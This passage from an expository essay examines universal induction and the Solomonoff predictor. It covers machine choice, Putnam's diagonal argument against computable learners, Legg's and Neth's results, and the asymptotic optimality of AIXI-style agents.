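Ebtekar and colleagues look for it in the learner's situation. They adopt the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's idea of favouring methods that are accessible to us, and they measure accessibility by the length of the shortest pointer. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but someone with a Unix shell and an Internet connection can point to it with a one-line download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title. Next year's sporting results are also a string, but no short command can retrieve them today.

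They give the universal machine its background information on a second input tape, an oracle, which holds the learner's stored files, software libraries and a snapshot of the World Wide Web. Let $q$ be the tape's contents and $M^q$ the universal prior of the machine with this tape attached. They call the machine and the tape together an "information vantage point".

This solves the problem of the 10,000-bit interpreter. If the learner has a copy on disk, a program needs to include only the interpreter's address. With a standard code that marks its own end, an address among a trillion positions takes about 80 bits. The bound for the 1,000-bit source drops from 11,000 to roughly 1,080 bits, plus a fixed number of bits for the instruction to look up the address, so the agent with 5,000 forecasts has a guarantee again.

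Their bound on the regret against a rival can now be stated exactly. Let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor whose code is $p$. Write $L$ for total log loss, and let $M^{p,q}$ be the prior of a machine that can read both $p$ and $q$. The quantity

$$I^q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

is the number of bits that reading the rival's code would save in predicting $x$, for a predictor that already has $q$. In other words, it is the information that $p$ holds about the data and $q$ does not. The theorem states that, for every finite string $x$,

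$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)\le I^q(p:x)+c,$$

where $c$ depends only on the underlying machine $U$. The proof uses dominance twice. A machine that can read $p$ can run it, so its prior gives $x$ at least a fixed fraction of the probability that $\mu_p$ gives it. Adding $q$ costs at most another constant factor, because programs are free to ignore $q$. Hence $\mu_p(x)$ is at most a constant times $M^{p,q}(x)$. Dividing by $M^q(x)$ and taking logarithms gives the inequality.

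The older bound on the regret was the length of the rival's shortest program, and the new bound can be far smaller. For example, a randomised algorithm may come with an infinite record of coin tosses. No finite program reproduces that record, so the old bound is infinite. But the tosses contain no information about the data, so $I^q(p:x)$ stays small.

A second theorem limits how much new information a clever engineer could put into a rival predictor. If a program of $r$ bits that can read $q$ and toss coins writes the predictor's code $p$, the expected information in $p$ about the data is at most $r$ bits plus a constant. Under the paper's assumption that engineers are physical systems that a computer could simulate, they cannot invent a predictor that does much better than $M^q$, except by luck or by obtaining information that $q$ lacks.

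### Whether accessibility can replace simplicity

This guarantee improves on the older one, which held "up to a constant" and was strong only if the world had a short description, something no learner can check. Ebtekar and colleagues don't assume this. They concede that $M^q$ may predict badly, and claim only that no realistic alternative would have done much better. The claim holds at every finite time and for every sequence. It also gives a non-arbitrary way to choose the machine, since the choice depends on the files and software the learner actually has.

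However, part of the arbitrariness remains in $c$. When $q$ is finite, as the authors note, $M^q$ is the classical Solomonoff predictor on another machine, so the construction amounts to advice about choosing a machine. Bad machines are still possible. Attaching the whole Web to the predictor that expected ones puts a good interpreter on the tape, but the program that fetches it still starts 1,671 bits behind, like every other program. The authors propose that people agree on a basic machine $U$ that keeps the constants small, perhaps one that is easy to build from physics. That is sensible, and nobody would choose the perverse machine on purpose, but people would have to agree on what counts as basic, which is the same agreement they needed to define "simple".

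Putting information on the tape is also different from learning from it. Suppose the tape records a million zeros and the predictor then starts afresh. The program "print 1" ignores the tape and keeps a fixed share of the prior, so the probability of a 1 never falls below a certain level, however many zeros the tape records. A predictor that had observed the same zeros one by one would have become nearly certain that the next bit would be zero. Ebtekar and colleagues describe this difference. Restarting gives a separate bound for each new task, while continuous learning gives a lower total over all of them. The rule "use all the information you hold" therefore doesn't settle whether to put the information on the tape or learn from it, and the two methods can give very different forecasts for the next bit.

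The most serious gap for a bounded agent is time. A method counts as accessible if a short program would eventually find it, however long the search takes. The paper notes that with infinite computation even Plato might have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. Ignoring search time doesn't weaken the theorems, because it enlarges the class of rival predictors they cover. But an engineer wouldn't call a method accessible if finding it took too long, and $M^q$ itself is accessible to no one because it is incomputable. The paper leaves the trade-off between computing time and data outside its analysis. The theorem also doesn't rank two practical predictors against each other, even though one may trail $M^q$ by ten bits and the other by ten million.

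The bound also holds only for log loss. Suppose we count wrong guesses instead, and build a sequence, as before, from the bits that the predictor considers less likely. The predictor then gets every bit wrong, while one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. Both rules contain almost no information about anything, so the corresponding inequality fails. The paper conjectures that a modified bound holds for other losses but does not prove one.

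### A code for every prior

Michael Timothy Bennett agrees that simplicity depends on the language and draws the opposite conclusion. Bennett's *The Wrong Razor* (2026) argues that the theory should give up description length altogether. Its main negative result is that, on any finite class of hypotheses, every prior that gives each of them a positive probability is within a factor of two of a simplicity prior for some prefix-free code. (In a prefix-free code no codeword is the beginning of another, so a reader always knows where one ends.)

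The reason is that a code can be built to match any prior to within a factor of two. Each hypothesis of probability $P$ gets a codeword of $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, rounded up. Kraft's inequality guarantees that a prefix-free code with these lengths exists, and rounding up reduces each weight by less than a factor of two. For example, four hypotheses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 get codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 5 bits, such as 0, 10, 110 and 11100. Their simplicity weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and about 0.03. If the prior had favoured the hypotheses in reverse order, a different code would have made the last one the simplest. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same observation about codes, as does Sterkenburg.

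The restriction to finite classes matters, though. If the list of hypotheses is infinite, no prior can favour all the complicated ones, since at most a thousand hypotheses can have a weight of 0.001 or more. Any prior must then give some preference to the beginning of the list, whatever language the list is written in. But the order of any finite part of the list can still be chosen freely, and a bounded agent may never get beyond that part.

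Bennett proposes replacing simplicity with weakness, which measures how many further commitments remain compatible with a correct policy. The instruction "keep the room between 18 and 22 degrees" is weaker than "keep it at exactly 20". If both have met every requirement so far, the weaker one leaves more ways of meeting the next. Bennett (2023) had already argued that the hypothesis most likely to generalise is the weakest, not the shortest, while *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) grants that shorter hypotheses also tend to generalise widely. According to the new paper, no change of code affects weakness, and choosing the weakest correct policy is Bayes optimal if the unseen requirements are exchangeable, meaning roughly that swapping them does not change the probabilities.

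That condition is an inductive bias like any other. The counting argument implies that no amount of past data could establish that the next requirement will respect the symmetry. The result also assumes the agent's body and the set of commitments open to it, which someone has to specify before anything can be counted. The April version of *The Wrong Razor* objects that invariance plus a natural reference machine still leaves the ranking of policies machine-dependent. Weakness doesn't depend on the code, but it seems to depend on the agent's embodiment instead. That may be better because a body is a physical fact, and Ebtekar and colleagues can say the same of a vantage point.

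### Occam's razor and dominance

Some accounts of algorithmic probability make very strong claims for Occam's razor, the maxim that, other things being equal, one should prefer the simplest explanation. *Randomness* promises an "objective and absolute version" of it, based on comparing two ways to produce a string of $n$ bits. Coin tosses produce the string directly with probability $2^{-n}$. If the tosses instead write a program for "the computer on our desk", they produce the string with probability at least $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its shortest program. For a string of 1,000 bits with a program of 100, the second way is at least $2^{900}$ times more likely. The arithmetic is right, but $\ell$ depends on the choice of computer, so the result does too.

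Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) derives Occam's razor from the assumption that our universe's program is drawn at random from all programs up to some great length. A short program that fits the observations can have any further bits added to it, so it accounts for more of those programs than a longer one does, and its predictions are the most likely to be right. Hutter says the conclusion depends on this "universal self-sampling assumption". Anyone who doubts that nature draws programs at random, or who asks which language they are written in, has no more reason to accept the razor than before.

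A more modest defence is that preferring simplicity is a good means to an end. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes a 2025 argument of this kind by Sterkenburg, who draws on statistical learning theory and does not assume that the true hypothesis is simple. The paper questions whether such a criterion promotes good decisions and calls "simplicity" vague. Learning theory can justify committing to some small class in advance, but the example modulo 19 suggests that it cannot justify choosing the straight lines over the strange cubics, because the two classes are equally small.

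Sterkenburg is more sceptical about universal induction itself. He argues that dominance explains its reliability and that simplicity adds nothing to the explanation. His evidence is that the same family of universal priors can be described in several ways, only some of which mention program length. For example, each program's bits could come from tossing a coin that lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of 100 ones then has a probability of about 1 in 38,000 and a program of ten zeros only 1 in 10 billion, so the longer program carries far more weight. Yet across all suitable universal machines, this coin gives exactly the same set of priors as a fair coin. The proof of the regret bound also relies on dominance alone.

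Sterkenburg is right about why a guarantee exists. But dominance requires only that each hypothesis's weight $w_i$ be greater than zero, while the guaranteed bound, $\log_2(1/w_i)$, depends on the size of that weight. The predictor that expected ones dominates every computable hypothesis and still gets its first 500 forecasts wrong. In the limit the weights make no difference to the guarantee, which is why Sterkenburg can set them aside. For an agent with only 500 observations, the guarantee's usefulness depends almost entirely on the weights. The reason for choosing them has to come from outside the convergence theorem, whether one calls it simplicity, accessibility or knowledge of the problem.

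## What is lost when the predictor must be computable

The bounds on universal induction hold after finitely many observations, but they apply to a predictor that no computer can run. Someone who has chosen a sensible universal machine still has to write a program. To count as computable, the program only has to produce each forecast eventually, using any amount of data, memory and time. Even then, no program can keep Solomonoff's guarantee, so Premise 2 of the critics' argument is more defensible as a claim about computation than as a claim about data.

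### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof a year before Solomonoff's 1964 paper. He was arguing against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Putnam treated such a definition as a design for a "universal learning machine" and set two conditions for it, which *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) restates in general terms. First, on any sequence that a program can generate, the machine should, from some point on, always give the correct next bit a probability above one half. Second, the machine should be computable. Putnam proved that no machine can meet both conditions.

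For any computable predictor, we can build a binary sequence that it predicts badly. At each step, we run the predictor on the bits so far and choose the value to which it gives the lower probability as the next bit, or 0 if both values have probability 1/2. The predictor gives every bit that appears a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss after $n$ steps is at least $n$ bits. But this procedure is itself a program for the sequence, so another computable predictor can use it to predict every bit with certainty and have zero log loss.

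In the earlier example this construction ran for only 500 steps, so a program could list the resulting bits. Here it runs forever, so a program can generate the sequence only by computing the predictor's forecasts. The construction also defines a sequence for the Solomonoff predictor, but no program can generate it.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very ordinary. For Laplace's rule, it is 010101…. The rule's first forecast is 1/2, so the construction chooses 0. The forecast for a 1 then drops to 1/3, so the next bit is a 1, which brings the forecast back to 1/2. Over 1,000 bits, the rule's total loss is about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the loss from always forecasting 1/2. If we mix Laplace's rule in equal weights with a rule that predicts this alternating sequence, the less likely first bit is a 1. That eliminates the alternating rule, and the construction produces 10010101….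 We could add that sequence too, but the new mixture would have a bad sequence of its own.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, use the same construction to prove that the universal prior is incomputable. If $M$ were computable, a program could generate the sequence $z$ that goes against $M$'s forecasts, and $M$ would give the first $t$ bits of $z$ a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But $M$ dominates every computable hypothesis, including "the sequence is $z$", so this probability can never fall below some fixed positive number, which contradicts the first bound once $t$ is large enough.

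How much a computable predictor loses in practice depends on its size. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg pointed out that the sequence that defeats a predictor is hardly more complex than the predictor itself, since its program consists of the predictor plus a few instructions for choosing the less likely bit. On such a sequence, a predictor of 1,000 bits loses at least a million bits in a million steps, while the Solomonoff predictor loses at most about 1,000 plus a constant. For a predictor of a trillion bits, roughly the size of a large neural network, the upper bound on the Solomonoff predictor's loss can also be about a trillion bits, so the theorem establishes no advantage for it until about a trillion steps. Nature is also unlikely to produce the sequence by accident, because producing it requires running the network, although an adversary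 with a copy could do so.

Carnap replied that he wanted to consider only laws of "finite span", in which the next bit depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. He thought no physicist would take seriously Putnam's example of a law about prime-numbered positions. A computable mixture can learn every law of finite span. Putnam's theorem shows that no program can learn all computable patterns, but a program can still learn a very broad class of them.

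Putnam thought that scientists escape the problem by using the hypothetico-deductive method, which keeps a list of the hypotheses people have proposed and predicts with the first one that fits the data. If someone ever proposes the true hypothesis, this method will settle on it. Sterkenburg, following an analysis by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, replies that the method's success depends on the list. No program can list all the computable hypotheses and only those, and a Bayesian given such a list could use it just as well. Both approaches do offer a way to build learners. For every computable pattern there is a computable mixture that learns it, though no computable mixture learns them all.

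### Semimeasures

A mixture over all computable probability measures is easy to define, but the measures are hard to list. A program may give consistent probabilities for every string up to a million bits and then hang on the next one, and no general test can detect this beforehand. Levin solved this by including the programs that hang in the mixture.

The same argument applies to ordinary functions. Suppose that a computable list $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ contained every computable function that always returns a value. Then $g(n)=f_n(n)+1$ would also be computable and always return a value, but it would differ from every function on the list. If the list also includes programs that may never return a value, $g$ can be on it without contradiction, say as $f_k$, because $f_k(k)$ may be undefined.

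For probabilities, hanging shows up as probability that goes missing. A semimeasure $\nu$ gives the empty string a probability of at most 1 and satisfies

$$\nu(x0)+\nu(x1)\le\nu(x).$$

A program might toss a coin and, on heads, print zeros forever. On tails it prints a single zero and then searches for an odd perfect number, printing nothing more until it finds one. If no such number exists, the string 0 has probability 1, but 00 has probability 1/2 and 01 has probability 0, so half the probability is lost after the first bit. Someone who simulates the program can confirm at once that 00 has a probability of at least 1/2, but may never learn whether the program will print a second bit after tails. Functions that a program can approximate from below in this way are called lower semicomputable.

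Unlike the computable measures, the lower semicomputable semimeasures can all go on one computable list. Their weighted sum $M$ is also lower semicomputable, so it belongs to the same class and still dominates every member. Putnam's argument seemed to rule this out. The class is also a natural one. *Beyond Almost-Sure Termination* (Icard, 2017) shows that it corresponds exactly to the probabilistic programs, including those that may never finish.

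It is less clear what the missing probability means. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Cole Wyeth and Hutter discuss whether it is the chance that the sequence ends or merely a defect in some of the predictors that the mixture combines. Sterkenburg objects to taking it to represent something like the end of the universe, because the case for studying bit sequences was that they can encode any learning problem, so the bits could encode that possibility too.

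### Forecasts that are only limits

Levin's move lets $M(x)$ be approximated from below, but a forecast is the ratio $M(x1)/M(x)$, and a ratio of two rising numbers can fall. Suppose that after an hour of computing the lower bounds are 0.03 for $M(x1)$ and 0.04 for $M(x)$, so the estimated forecast is 0.75. Overnight, more programs turn out to print $x$ followed by a 0. The bound for $M(x)$ rises to 0.10, and the estimate falls to 0.30. A week later a short program prints $x1$, which adds 0.10 to both bounds. They are now 0.13 and 0.20, and the estimate is 0.65. The estimate will eventually settle, but nobody can tell whether it already has. The forecast is therefore limit-computable. Leike and Hutter describe a program of this kind as an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take its current answer.

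A cleverer method of calculation can't improve on this. Leike and Hutter proved that the forecasts are not even lower semicomputable, and Sterkenburg gives a shorter proof. Suppose that a program could approach every forecast from below. Compute in parallel lower bounds on the forecast of another 1 after each of the strings 1, 11, 111 and so on. The predictor learns the sequence of all ones, so one of these bounds must eventually exceed 1/2. Append a 0 to the string where this happens. Then continue with ones until a bound exceeds 1/2 again, append another 0, and repeat.

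This procedure is a program, and it prints a sequence in which the predictor favours a 1 just before every 0. Each 0 adds more than one bit to the predictor's loss, and there are infinitely many 0s, so its total loss is infinite. But the Solomonoff predictor's total loss on any computable sequence is finite, so its forecasts can't be lower semicomputable. This is essentially Putnam's 1963 proof, because his assumed only that a program could find a point at which the predictor favoured a 1.

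Even if we accept limit-computable forecasts as legitimate, there is no best predictor of that kind, because the diagonal construction works at this level too. For any limit-computable predictor there is a limit-computable sequence that it never learns, and Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level of incomputability. The Solomonoff predictor does about as well as all computable predictors and many others, but not as well as every predictor that is as computable as itself.

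### Stopping the computation

To use a forecast, someone must stop the computation and read off the answer. Sterkenburg poses a dilemma about this step. If a program can decide when to stop, then the approximation and the stopping rule together form a computable predictor, which fails on the sequence Putnam constructs. If no program can decide this, nobody has a method for making the forecasts.

A careful stopping rule does not avoid the problem. One such rule stops when the estimate has moved by less than 0.01 during the last billion steps. Because the estimates converge, this rule always stops eventually, which makes the combination of estimate and rule computable. But on some sequence, it will keep stopping just before a program that matters prints its next bit. Random stopping times don't help either. Legg notes that whoever generates the sequence can estimate the predictor's probabilities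 closely enough to keep it at about the level of guessing.

If the world computes at a limited speed, requiring a predictor to be computable does not by itself sacrifice much of practical importance. Legg describes a small, fixed program that eventually predicts every sequence whose $n$th bit some program can print within $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and follows the first one, in a fixed order, whose output matches the data. It can keep failing only if the environment takes more than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit for infinitely many $n$. That is already more than $10^{30}$ steps at the hundredth bit, and a world with limited computing speed could not keep producing such a sequence.

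The predictor would take far too long to run. On a machine that performs $10^{18}$ steps per second, its forecast after 50 bits would take about 160,000 years. Practical predictors have to be far faster, and Putnam's argument still applies to them. Legg points out that the argument carries over to any measure of complexity that counts time or memory, provided that flipping one bit takes little of either. If a predictor takes a second to make each forecast, another machine of similar speed with a copy of the predictor can produce a sequence that the predictor never learns, at nearly one bit per second. This version of the argument is the one that matters for a bounded agent, and it concerns how much computing the agent can do compared with its environment.

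### Legg's result on powerful predictors

Solomonoff's theory can be stated in a few lines, and Legg asked whether an equally elegant theory could exist for computable predictors if it had to cover only simple sequences. He let the predictor use unlimited time and data, and counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes.

A computable predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least $n$, up to a constant. The predictor fails on its own diagonal sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity greater than $n$. But the sequence is at most slightly more complex than the predictor, so the predictor cannot be much simpler than $n$.

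Predictors of about this size exist. Let $h$ be the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. A predictor with $h$ built in can run all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed the next bit. It then predicts the bit printed by one whose earlier output matches the data. Once the sequence is long enough, only the $h$ endless programs are still printing, so the predictor chooses only among them. For $n=1{,}000$, the predictor takes at most about 1,021 bits, plus a constant.

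Almost all of those bits encode $h$, which the predictor could never compute itself because no general method can calculate $h$ from $n$. In this construction, the complexity that Legg's theorem requires is therefore one fact about which programs run forever, rather than sophisticated technique.

Legg also proved that in any consistent formal system, once $n$ is large enough, no particular predictor can be proved to learn every sequence up to complexity $n$, even though such predictors exist. Otherwise, a program could search the system's proofs until it found such a proof for some predictor $p$, and then print $p$. The program needs only about $\log n$ bits to specify $n$, plus a fixed number of bits for the rest, so $p$ would have a description of that length. But every such predictor has a complexity of at least about $n$, which is a contradiction for large $n$. Legg estimates that for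 reasonable choices of system and machine, the limit is at an $n$ of around 1,000.

The unprovable statement covers every sequence up to a complexity of a thousand bits, including those whose next bit takes longer to compute than any limit we could write down. The result is therefore less damaging to serious programs than the threshold, only 125 bytes, suggests. For sequences that meet the $2^n$ limit, Legg's proof about the small program takes a paragraph. He concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become "mainly an experimental endeavour". That follows if "very general" includes sequences that are practically impossible to compute. For the rest, the obstacle is the amount of computation required, which his theorems do not account for. Legg acknowledges this when he suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how fast a predictor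 learns.

### Neth's dilemma

Advocates of universal induction have a reply to the charge that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and another to the charge that no computer can run the predictor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that they can't use both. His argument runs as follows:

1. Different universal machines give different forecasts. The reply is that the Solomonoff predictors converge with one another as data accumulate.
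2. No computer can run any of these predictors. The reply is that people can use computable approximations.
3. An approximation that someone can actually use is a computable probability measure.
4. Every computable probability measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two different measures can exclude different sequences.
5. When one measure excludes something that the other allows, nothing ensures that the two will converge.
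6. So anyone who relies on approximations can no longer dismiss the choice of machine by appealing to convergence.

The convergence in step 1 follows from a theorem David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. If a prior $p'$ gives positive probability to everything that $p$ does, then $p$ assigns probability one to their predictions converging, even about the whole infinite future. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so they meet this condition. Step 3 requires a probability measure rather than a semimeasure, because incoherent probabilities can lead an agent to accept bets that lose money whatever happens. Step 4 is Putnam's diagonal argument.

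Two people watching a coin illustrate step 5. The first is certain that the coin is fair, and the second gives equal weights to "the coin is fair" and "the result is always zero". After twenty zeros, the first still gives the next zero a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it more than 0.999999. The first gives probability 0 to the zeros continuing forever, the second gives it nearly 1, and more zeros increase the disagreement. At the outset, the second person gave this growing disagreement a probability of 1/2. Neth cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that generalises the example. If a prior $p$ gives positive probability to something that $p'$ gives probability 0, then $p$ must also give positive probability to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as both are updated on the same data.

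The argument is valid, and the choice of machine is only one source of disagreement. Two engineers who use the same machine may also disagree forever if they cut off the computation in different ways.

A defender of approximation could require all acceptable approximations to allow the same sequences. Neth answers that they would then all exclude some of the same computable sequences, and universal induction was supposed to avoid such assumptions. The defence is stronger if two approximations both give positive weight to every source that a program can simulate within some generous time limit. If the data come from one of those sources, each approximation converges to the true probabilities, and hence to the other, whatever the two exclude elsewhere. Neth would point out that this assumes more than computability. Given Legg's example of the $2^n$ limit, though, the extra assumption looks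 mild, and the main difficulty is again how long such a predictor would take to run. In *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) study agreement between computable priors about events in the near future, and use it to characterise which sequences count as random.

A referee suggested another defence to Neth. Someone might hold an incomputable Solomonoff prior and use computable approximations only to report it, much as people who write 3.14 for π don't believe that this is its exact value. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma, but doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior it cannot compute. The comparison with π also has a weakness, because we know how far 3.14 is from the true value but have no such error bound for approximations to a Solomonoff forecast.

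The other option is to keep convergence and accept that the predictor is "essentially uncomputable". Neth thinks this makes it useless as a guide for scientists or AI designers. The best reply is that the predictor can serve as an upper bound or a definition even if no one can run it, just as engineers can use the Carnot engine as a limit on efficiency without building one. But this reply gives up the claim that the predictor is a procedure designers can follow, and it leaves open whether the advice to approximate the ideal still has some value.

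A bounded agent loses less from Neth's dilemma than it seems. Neth grants, for the sake of argument, that convergence in the limit gives Solomonoff predictors a desirable kind of objectivity. But any set of forecasts over a finite lifetime can come from some universal predictor, so convergence does not protect a short-lived agent from a badly chosen universal Turing machine. The agent's designer would need a reason for choosing a particular machine even if the predictor did not have to be approximated.

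### Wyeth's anytime algorithm

Because semimeasures are awkward, several people have tried to avoid them. Rescaling $M$'s forecasts so that they add up to one gives a true probability measure, but its values, unlike $M$'s, are not lower semicomputable. Another idea is to remove from $M$ every program that prints only finitely many bits. Leike and Hutter show that on some universal machines the result isn't even limit-computable, so an ordinary computer could not produce approximations that converge to it.

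The most natural candidate is a mixture of only the computable probability measures. Hutter and Muchnik (2004), in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, described a mixture of this type as "not even approximable". Wyeth (2026), in *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, shows that such a mixture can be approximated with suitable weights, using a construction he worked out with Ebtekar and Hutter.

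The obstacle was that no one can tell which programs compute a probability measure. Wyeth's algorithm modifies every program so that it computes one. It treats the program's outputs as successively narrower ranges for the probability of each string and checks that the ranges are consistent as they arrive. If they become inconsistent, the algorithm ignores all output from that point on. If the program stalls, the algorithm uses the ranges it has so far. In either case, it fills in the remaining probabilities by a fixed rule.

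A program that computes a probability measure eventually outputs all its ranges, so the repair leaves its measure unchanged. Any other program outputs only finitely many, and a fixed rule completes these into a computable measure. The algorithm can then add up the repaired measures with positive weights that sum to one. Its estimates may change at any time, though, because a program that has output nothing for a trillion steps may still output another range.

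The resulting mixture of computable measures has no missing probability and dominates every computable measure, so the regret bound against computable predictors holds for it. Wyeth argues that this weakens the case for $M$ as the canonical choice. The main technical advantage of $M$ is that a program can approach its values from below, but prediction requires forecasts, which are only limit-computable for both mixtures. With suitable weights, a mixture of computable measures also converges on every Martin-Löf random sequence, unlike the universal predictor in Hutter and Muchnik's fair-coin example. Wyeth expects his algorithm to work with those weights too, but leaves checking this to others.

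The new mixture doesn't dominate $M$, and on some sequences it falls further and further behind. It also doesn't keep up with every limit-computable predictor, since no limit-computable predictor can. Someone who has to make a forecast today is still limited to a computable predictor. Any computable schedule for how long to run the algorithm before each forecast produces one, and Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which it loses at least one bit at every step.

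## What carries over from prediction to action

In the theorems about prediction, forecasts don't affect the sequence, so every wrong forecast produces evidence against the hypotheses behind it. An agent's actions, however, partly determine what it observes, so it may never get evidence against a false belief about an action it never takes. This difference is the main reason the guarantee is weaker for AIXI than for the Solomonoff predictor.

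### Optimal by its own prior

A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for every possible history. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let a discount function give the reward of step $k$ the weight $\gamma_k$. The value of $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ of $t-1$ steps, is the expected weighted average of the rewards still to come:

$$V_\nu^\pi(h)=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbf{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k\,\Big|\,h\Big],\qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k.$$

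Under geometric discounting with a factor of 0.9, for example, the next reward gets 10 per cent of the total weight, the one after it 9 per cent, and so on. The fixed lifetime in the earlier formula for AIXI corresponds to weights of 1 up to step $m$ and 0 afterwards.

Now let $\xi$ be the mixture of all semicomputable environments, each with its prior weight $w_\nu$. AIXI is a policy with the highest possible value in $\xi$, which at the start of its life is

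$$V_\xi^\pi=\sum_\nu w_\nu V_\nu^\pi.$$

AIXI maximises its average reward over environments, weighted by its own prior. By construction, no policy has a higher average, but an agent with a different prior is optimal in the same sense. Suppose lever A gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, while lever B either gives 1 at every step or breaks the machine, after which every reward is 0. An agent that assigns the good outcome a probability of 0.6 pulls B, and one that assigns it 0.4 pulls A. Each maximises its own average, but if B breaks the machine, the first agent gets no reward from then on.

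Part of the prediction guarantee carries over to action. As Leike and Hutter note, AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value while it follows that policy. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report, makes a broader claim, describing AIXI as inheriting the optimality guarantees of Solomonoff induction and implicitly solving the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. But AIXI inherits these guarantees only for the consequences of actions it takes, so an agent that always pulls A can forecast A's payments perfectly and still be wrong about B forever.

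### Optimality in the limit

A standard that doesn't depend on the prior compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment $\mu$. Write $V^*_\mu(h)$ for the highest value that any policy can reach after the history $h$. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two versions of the standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of environments if, in each of them,

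$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t})-V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty,$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history that the agent has in fact produced before step $t$. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps tends to zero. A weakly optimal agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, so long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak standard in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments.

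A much smaller Bayesian agent stops exploring for a reason we can calculate. It has two actions. "Up" always gives a reward of 0.5. "Down" gives 0 until some step $T$ and 1 from then on, or else 0 forever. The agent's prior assigns probability 1/2 to "forever" and $2^{-(T+1)}$ to each $T$, and it discounts future rewards by 0.9 per step. Trying down loses 0.05 if the reward is still 0 and gains 0.5 if it has risen to 1, so a trial is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 1/11. After a failed trial at step 4 or later, the remaining values of $T$ have a total probability of at most 1/17, and the agent never tries down again. If the reward for down rises at step 1,000, the agent will forgo half of the available reward at every step from then on. By its own prior it has made no mistake, because it gave that starting time a probability of $2^{-1001}$. Other priors only postpone the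 last trial, since the weights of infinitely many starting times must eventually become small.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic agent can meet the strong standard in all deterministic computable environments, whichever computable discount function is used. For example, suppose the discount is again 0.9, up pays 0.5 and down pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop choosing down three times in a row, because at the start of each such run its value is below 0.37 when 0.5 is available. Now suppose that, after that point, the third consecutive down and every later down pay 1 instead. The agent never chooses down three times in a row, so it never sees the change and still earns at most 0.5, while choosing down from then on would be worth 0.81.

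The argument fails for an agent that randomises. Such an agent can let its probability of exploring shrink to zero and still explore infinitely often, so that exploration barely lowers its expected value at any late step. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to construct an "inquisitive" agent called Inq. It meets the strong standard in all computable environments, including those that involve chance, provided that its horizon does not grow without limit. Inq considers exploratory expeditions of every length and follows each with a probability tied to the information it expects to gain. It decides at each step whether to continue, because committing to long expeditions would make its value drop sharply and repeatedly.

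Whether an agent can meet the weak standard also depends on how far ahead it looks. With the weights $\gamma_k=1/(k(k+1))$, half of the weight at step $t$ falls on rewards from step $2t$ onward, so the agent always looks about as far ahead as it has already lived. To rule out a reward that comes only after a long run of bad actions, it would have to explore for stretches as long as its life so far, and these would take up a fixed share of its time. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no agent meets even the weak standard under these weights.

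Under geometric discounting, they construct an agent that does. It keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts taking random actions for about $\log t$ steps. These bursts eventually grow longer than any span that matters to the agent, and over enough of them it will try any sequence of actions that could refute a false hypothesis that loses it significant reward.

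An asymptotically optimal agent can still take a very long time to learn to act well. Suppose that a sequence of ten up-or-down moves, beginning and ending with moves the agent would not otherwise make, opens a lock, after which every step gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.1. At a discount of 0.9, opening the lock is worth at least 0.35. If the agent's current hypothesis contains no lock, it can find the combination only during its bursts of random exploration, and the expected number of successes reaches one only after more than $10^{18}$ steps. Trying all 1,024 combinations in order would take at most 10,240 moves. The random searcher would be asymptotically optimal, and so would a copy of it that explored a million times less often.

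The critics' second premise, that the guarantees concern unlimited data, fits these theorems much better than it fits Solomonoff's. The prediction theorem gives a numerical bound on total error, while weak and strong asymptotic optimality give no numerical bounds at all. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that "in practise we usually care about more immediate behaviour", and they expect it to be challenging to find formal definitions that meet this need.

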